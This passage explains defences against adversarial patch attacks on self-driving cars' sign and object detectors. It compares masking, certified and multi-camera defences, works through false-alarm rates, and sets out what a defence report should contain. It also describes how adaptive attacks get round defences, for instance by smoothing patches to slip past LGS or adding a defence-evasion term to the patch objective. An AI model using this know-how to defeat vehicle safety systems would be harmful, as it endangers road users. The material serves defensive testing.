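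To distinguish a violation rate of 20% from one of 40%, the tester needs about 80 runs for each driver. Reinforcement learning can also give very different results each time a network is trained. In the IGCARL tests, DARRL's success rate at a limit of 0.03 had a reported spread of ±23 percentage points. The tester should therefore train at least five drivers by each method and compute new patches for each one. If the drivers trained by reinforcement learning still run the sign less often, designers will have good evidence that the training helps.

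## Adding a defence and testing again

Changing how a driving policy learns is one way to protect a car from patches. Developers can also train the sign detector on patched images, mask suspicious areas of each frame, compare frames and cameras, check the result against a map or another sensor, or filter the planned path. Each defence has drawbacks, such as added computing time or unnecessary braking, and fails to stop some attacks. The tester therefore has to repeat the patch test with the defence running, against an attacker who knows about it.

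### Training on patched images

Developers can paste patches into the training pictures and keep the correct labels, so that the network learns to recognise a sign despite the pattern. This adds no delay on the road, but training takes much more computation. *IPG* (2025) notes that a patch can appear in so many places in a detector's training pictures that computing a new one at every training step is impractical. If developers reuse a limited set of patches, an attacker can compute one that is unlike any of them.

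*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a small test, with printed patches, of a robust training method for sign classifiers. The researchers stuck two printed bars on a 35 mph sign, covering about 19% of its surface, and photographed it from four distances. Four ordinary classifiers identified the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and the same four networks trained with the new method did so in 12. The 16 cases come from only four photographs, the farthest taken from 4.6 metres, whereas a car at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop. The researchers computed the patches using other models and left patches designed against the newly trained networks to future work. The improvement may therefore mean only that patches made for other models work less well on these networks.

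### Finding and masking the patch

Another approach is to search each frame for areas that look like a patch and paint over them before the frame reaches the detector. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences using 94 patches and 11 detectors. Most of the patches were designed to hide people. The table shows the average precision for people (a score out of 100) with three defences, averaged over the detectors. The clean-image scores come from the paper's supplement.

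| Defence | Score without patches | Average score with hiding patches | Lowest score with hiding patches | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7 | 30.7 | not given | none |
| SAC | 92.7 | 60.9 | 20.6 | 44 ms |
| NutNet | 89.4 | 76.5 | 55.8 | 71 ms |
| PAD | 91.4 | 76.1 | 41.0 | about 30 s |

A camera running at 20 frames a second delivers a frame every 50 milliseconds, so only SAC could keep up on the hardware in this test. In the 30 seconds PAD takes to process one image, a car at 30 mph travels about 400 metres. PAD also did worse than many other defences on photographs of printed patches because it tended to mistake people for patches, an error that could make the defence hide a pedestrian when used in a car.

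SAC's average hides poor results on unfamiliar patterns. It scored only 4.2 against AdvCloak, a patch type absent from its training data. When Zheng's group retrained SAC on a wider collection that still excluded AdvCloak, the score rose to 71.3. *DisPatch* (2025), which presents a competing defence, found that SAC helped against only one of three hiding attacks.

Another limit of masking is that painting over a hiding patch removes the pattern but does not restore the part of the road sign underneath. If a poster covers the sign's whole face, masking it leaves the detector nothing to recognise. Masking suits appearing attacks better, because there is no real sign under the patch to restore. In a test with a patch that detectors mistook for a person, PAD and NutNet reduced the false-detection score to zero on all six detectors, while SAC made little difference on several.

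### PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no patch within stated limits can change the result on certain images. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) showed how to add one to any image classifier. The method covers different parts of the image in turn and compares the classifier's predictions, so it does not need to find the patch.

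Suppose the image is 224 pixels square and the defence must withstand one square patch of up to 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the image. With six mask positions along each side, the spacing and width of the masks are

spacing = (224 − 32 + 1) / 6, rounded up = 33 pixels

mask width = 32 + 33 − 1 = 64 pixels

This gives 36 overlapping masks. Wherever the patch is, at least one mask covers it completely.

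In the first round, the software makes 36 copies of the image, masks a different area in each, and classifies them all. If every copy gets the same label, the software returns that label. For example, a patch may make the classifier read a stop sign as an 80 km/h limit. The copy whose mask covers the whole patch then gets the correct label, "stop". Another copy, whose mask covers part of the patch, gets "yield", and the other 34 still get "80".

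In the second round, the software checks the two minority labels. It adds each of the 36 masks in turn to the copy labelled "stop" and classifies the results. The patch is already hidden in this copy, so all 36 answers should be "stop", and the software returns that label. When it does the same with the copy labelled "yield", one of the added masks covers the patch and changes the answer to "stop". The answers differ, so the software rejects "yield". If no minority label passes, it returns the majority label from the first round.

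The proof requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. If it does, the mask that covers the patch gives the correct label in the first round, so the masked copies cannot all agree on a wrong label. A wrong minority label fails the second round, because one of the added masks covers the patch and restores the correct label. If the correct label is in the minority, it passes. The result is therefore correct whatever the patch looks like and wherever it is, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence.

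To certify an image, the tester checks all 666 pairs of masks, including each mask paired with itself. In 2021 tests on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the method certified 62.1% of test images against a patch covering 2% of the image area and classified 83.9% of clean images correctly.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 75.5% for the same patch size with a single round of masking. By the paper's formula, that setting requires 1,176 masked copies of each image, compared with 36 for PatchCleanser when its first-round predictions agree. CertMask's voting rule returns a label that appears exactly six times, because exactly six masks cover the patch. An attacker could try to make a false label appear six times too, or make a seventh copy give the correct label, which would leave the decision to the majority. The paper's theorems concern whether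 the masks cover the patch, not whether the vote withstands these attacks, so a tester should ask for a proof that it does before relying on the 75.5%.

### Why the guarantee does not cover a moving car

PatchCleanser protects the label given to a whole image, but a car must first find the sign in the scene. If a patch stops the detector from drawing a box around the sign, a separate classifier never receives an image for the defence to protect.

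The guarantee also covers only small patches. In a tight crop of a stop sign 75 centimetres wide, a 2% patch is about 11 centimetres across, while the two bars in the test of robust training covered 19% of the sign. A guarantee for one patch also does not cover two separate stickers unless a single mask can cover both. Developers can include masks for two patches, but Xiang and colleagues then certified only 45.8% of a sample of ImageNet images against two 1% patches, compared with 63.2% against one 2% patch. The proof also assumes that every pixel outside the patch stays the same, which may not be true when a retroreflective patch dazzles the camera.

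A certified accuracy of 62.1% is the share of separate photographs for which the proof holds, not the probability that a car will stop. A car approaching a sign captures a series of similar frames, which may all fail together. The main setting took 0.67 seconds per image on the researchers' hardware, during which a car at 30 mph travels 9 metres. A faster setting took 0.08 seconds but certified only 44.3% of images. Xiang and colleagues suggest running the defence on only some of the frames or using several processors.

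A car on the road also cannot determine whether the image it has just received would qualify for a certificate. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) proved in *MRCert* that earlier masking methods can never certify an image whose patch is fooling the classifier. Those methods require every masked copy to get the same label as the unmasked image, but covering the patch changes the label. Their own method uses different numbers of masks for clean and patched images, and it certified 35.1% of ImageNet images containing a patch 16 pixels wide.

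### Certified results for signs and detectors

Traffic signs are harder to certify than most photographs because a few digits can determine the class, and a mask large enough to cover the patch can also cover the number on a speed limit sign. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applied PatchCleanser to German signs and certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of images, depending on the classifier. Training the classifiers on signs hidden by pairs of PatchCleanser's masks raised certified accuracy to between 53.5% and 60.0%. Accuracy against actual computed patches was higher, at 80.9% to 85.7%, as expected, because certification counts an image as a failure if any patch might succeed on it.

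*PatchDEMUX* extends such guarantees to classifiers that give several labels to one image, but driving also requires locating each object. For detectors, the main certified result is still *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022). It draws horizontal and vertical lines across the image, hides everything on one side of each line, runs the detector on the rest, and combines the boxes. The method does not require the patch's size or shape to be specified in advance.

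The guarantee is weak when the patch is on the object. With a 1% patch on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, the method certified 15.5% of objects with one detector and 11.7% with another. When the patch was far from the object, the figures were 41.5% and 34.9%. An object counted as certified if the method was guaranteed to produce a correctly labelled box that overlapped it at all, so the box might locate it poorly. No later certified result for detectors appears to have replaced these. Zheng and colleagues still used ObjectSeeker and its 2021 predecessor, DetectorGuard, as the certified defences in their 2025 comparison.

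Certified detection aims to guarantee a warning when a patch is present, rather than recover the correct label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Chan, 2025) extended this approach to images that earlier methods could not certify, including some that the classifier gets wrong. A warning is easier to guarantee than a correct label, but an attacker can trigger it on purpose, and the car still has to decide what to do.

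### Comparing cameras and frames

*AD²*, published in February 2026, tested attacks on two end-to-end driving agents in CARLA and then trained a network to detect those attacks. One attack imitated the blur that sound waves can cause by disturbing a camera's image stabiliser. Another reproduced electromagnetic interference, which adds coloured stripes to the picture. The third added faint digital changes that make object detectors register objects that are not there. The attackers could not query or inspect the agents, and they did not interfere with the lidar or other sensors.

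The agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, drove the same 1,130-metre route in dense traffic at 20 frames a second. Without an attack, the driving score was 100 for Transfuser and 74.2 for Interfuser. The table gives their scores when the attack altered every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh frame.

| Attack | Transfuser, every frame | Every 4th | Every 11th | Interfuser, every frame | Every 4th | Every 11th |
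|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.1 | 18.0 | 36.0 | 1.5 | 26.1 | 70.0 |
| Ghost objects, weaker | 23.4 | 1.1 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 42.0 |
| Ghost objects, stronger | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 35.0 | 42.0 |
| Interference, low | 13.0 | 13.0 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 100 | 60.0 |
| Interference, medium | 69.9 | 100 | 21.6 | 100 | 42.0 | 70.0 |
| Interference, high | 0.3 | 100 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 12.6 | 100 |

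Constant blur caused the fall in score of more than 99% that the paper highlights. Transfuser hit something 11 times and ran three red lights before getting stuck about two thirds of the way along the route. With severe interference in every frame, it received a similar score because it got stuck after about three metres, although it committed no infractions.

The smaller differences are much less reliable because the researchers appear to have run each setting only once, and a single collision with another vehicle lowers a perfect score to 60. Interfuser scored 100 in three of the attacked runs, higher than its score without an attack. These results show that camera disturbances can cause disastrous driving, but not how often each kind would.

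The detection network, also called AD², receives pictures from three cameras with overlapping views and compares each set with the previous one. It labels the current set as clean, blurred, disturbed by interference or altered with ghost objects. The researchers trained it on 11,210 samples from one route and tested it on 4,450 from another. AD² labelled every test sample correctly and took 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a workstation graphics card. A competing network, CyberDet, reached 98.1% accuracy and took 0.26 milliseconds.

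AD² was trained on the same three kinds of attack used in the test. Methods that looked for unusual images without first learning the attacks could recognise blur but could not reliably recognise the other two. The researchers did not test printed patches or an attacker who knew about the detector. They argue that evading it with sound or radio signals would require very precise control, which is plausible but does not apply to an attacker using a printed patch.

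AD² may also miss printed patches. A patch on a sign is a real object, so overlapping cameras record it in matching positions and it grows smoothly as the car approaches. Comparing the images may therefore reveal nothing unusual. A better check might look for changes in what an object appears to be, such as when the detector labels it a stop sign in one frame and a person in the next. This check would need object labels, which an end-to-end model may not produce, and it would miss a patch that causes the same error in every frame.

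### Maps, lidar and fixed safety rules

A map that records a stop sign can make up for a camera that misses it, as it did for Shen's simulated car. The sign memory in some production cars accidentally gives similar protection. Using a map means keeping it up to date and deciding whether to trust it or the camera when they disagree. Any car that obeys unmapped signs also remains vulnerable to false ones.

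Lidar and radar can confirm that a person or vehicle is in the way but cannot read a printed sign. Adding lidar also does not guarantee an independent check. Transfuser and Interfuser both received correct lidar data throughout the tests in *AD²*, yet blurred camera images made both fail. Their networks combine camera and lidar features before planning, so bad camera features can still affect the path. An independent check would need a separate program to compare the planned path with the obstacles lidar or radar detects.

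Interfuser includes a safety controller that applies fixed rules to the network's outputs before it sends commands to the steering, throttle and brakes. The researchers credit it with Interfuser's generally smaller losses, although the two agents also differ in other ways. Even without an attack, the controller made Interfuser drive slowly, stop unnecessarily and run out of time after 74% of the route. The controller also uses the network's own map of nearby objects, so a patch that removes an object from that map also removes it from the safety check.

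A path filter based on lidar would avoid that problem and would be a natural addition to the planners that DERAIL attacked, which had no such filter. But a rule against hitting obstacles will not stop a car from running a stop sign at an empty junction. To prevent that, the filter would need its own source of information about the sign, such as a map.

### What a low error rate means on the road

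A detector that checks every frame can have a tiny error rate and still be unusable. At 20 frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% gives

20 × 3,600 × 0.001 = 72 false alarms an hour

AD² raised no false alarms on its 1,780 clean test samples, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.17%, or about 121 false alarms an hour at 20 frames a second. Xiang and colleagues found that DetectorGuard raised false alarms on 1.4% to 5.2% of clean photographs, depending on the detector and the collection. At the same frame rate, even the lowest of those rates would produce about 1,000 false alarms an hour.

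Developers can reduce false alarms by having the system respond only after several alarms in a row. If 0.1% of frames caused a false alarm and errors were independent, the chance of false alarms in three given frames would be 0.001³, or one in a billion. But the same reflection or unusual poster may cause errors in many successive frames. In the clustered column below, 0.1% of frames still cause a false alarm, but each false alarm is assumed, for illustration, to have an 80% chance of being followed by another in the next frame.

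| Alarms required in a row | False warnings, independent errors | False warnings, clustered errors | Added delay | Distance travelled at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 an hour | 14 an hour | none | none |
| 2 | 1 in 14 hours | 12 an hour | 0.05 s | 0.7 m |
| 3 | 1 in 13,900 hours | 9 an hour | 0.10 s | 1.3 m |
| 10 | practically none | 2 an hour | 0.45 s | 6.0 m |

Requiring three alarms in a row before issuing a warning would remove almost all false warnings if the detector's errors were independent, but would barely help if they clustered. Only recordings of ordinary driving can show which case is closer to the truth. The recordings need to be long, because a detector that raises no false warnings in 100 hours could still average one every 33 hours. At that rate, 1,000 cars each driving ten hours a day would have about 300 false warnings daily.

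Attackers can also exploit the rule. In *AD²*, blurring every fourth frame cut Transfuser's score to 18, but this attack would never trigger a rule that requires three consecutive alarms. Counting alarms over a short period, such as three in any 12 frames, would catch it but allow more false warnings. A false warning that turns off cruise control is a nuisance, but one that makes the car brake hard in traffic can cause a crash. An attacker who can set off the alarm deliberately also gains an easy way to stop the car.

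### Attacking the defence

A patch computed for an undefended detector shows how the defence handles attackers who do not know about it. In an adaptive attack, the tester includes the defence in the calculation. With the notation of the earlier patch objective, one version is

adaptive objective(p) = average over views t of [ L( f( A(x, p, t) ) ) + c × S( A(x, p, t) ) ]

S measures how strongly the defence reacts to the patch, and c sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding that reaction. The calculation now favours patterns that fool the detector without triggering the defence.

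LGS, another defence in the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, looks for areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. An attacker can counter this by making the patch smoother, which many attackers already do to help a pattern work from farther away. Zheng's group found that smoother patches bypassed LGS more easily. SAC failed more clearly. When the group repeated an adaptive attack from the paper that had introduced SAC, the attack easily bypassed the defence. SAC's score of 60.9 against ordinary patches is therefore little evidence that it would protect against an informed attacker.

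PAD held up much better, which could mean that it is robust or that the attack was too weak. The researchers could not compute gradients through the large image-segmentation model that PAD relies on, so they made the patch resemble its surroundings, hoping that PAD would overlook it. A further test could compute gradients through a substitute for the segmentation model or estimate them from queries. For defences that make random choices, the attacker can average the objective over many draws, just as patch designers average over views.

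A certified defence needs no adaptive test within the limits of its proof. The tester should still try patches that exceed those limits, such as a larger sheet or two stickers. The tester should also test the whole car, because the proof covers only the network's output.

### The minimum for a defence report

A defence report should let another tester repeat the experiment and work out what the defence adds. At a minimum, it should contain:

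- the patch sizes and number of patches tested, where they were in the scene, and what the attacker knew about the car and the defence
- results with the defence on and off, for clean signs, plain patches and computed patches of the same size
- results for kinds of patch that the developers did not use to build or tune the defence
- the adaptive attack's objective, how the tester obtained gradients or queries, and how many attempts each attack had
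- false warnings per hour of ordinary driving, the number of hours and conditions recorded, and what the car does after a warning
- the delay on the car's own computer, including any wait for repeated alarms, and how far the car travels in that time
- closed-loop results at several speeds, with the number of runs, violations, collisions and unnecessary stops
- for a certified defence, the exact guarantee, the patch limits and the share of test images or objects it covers
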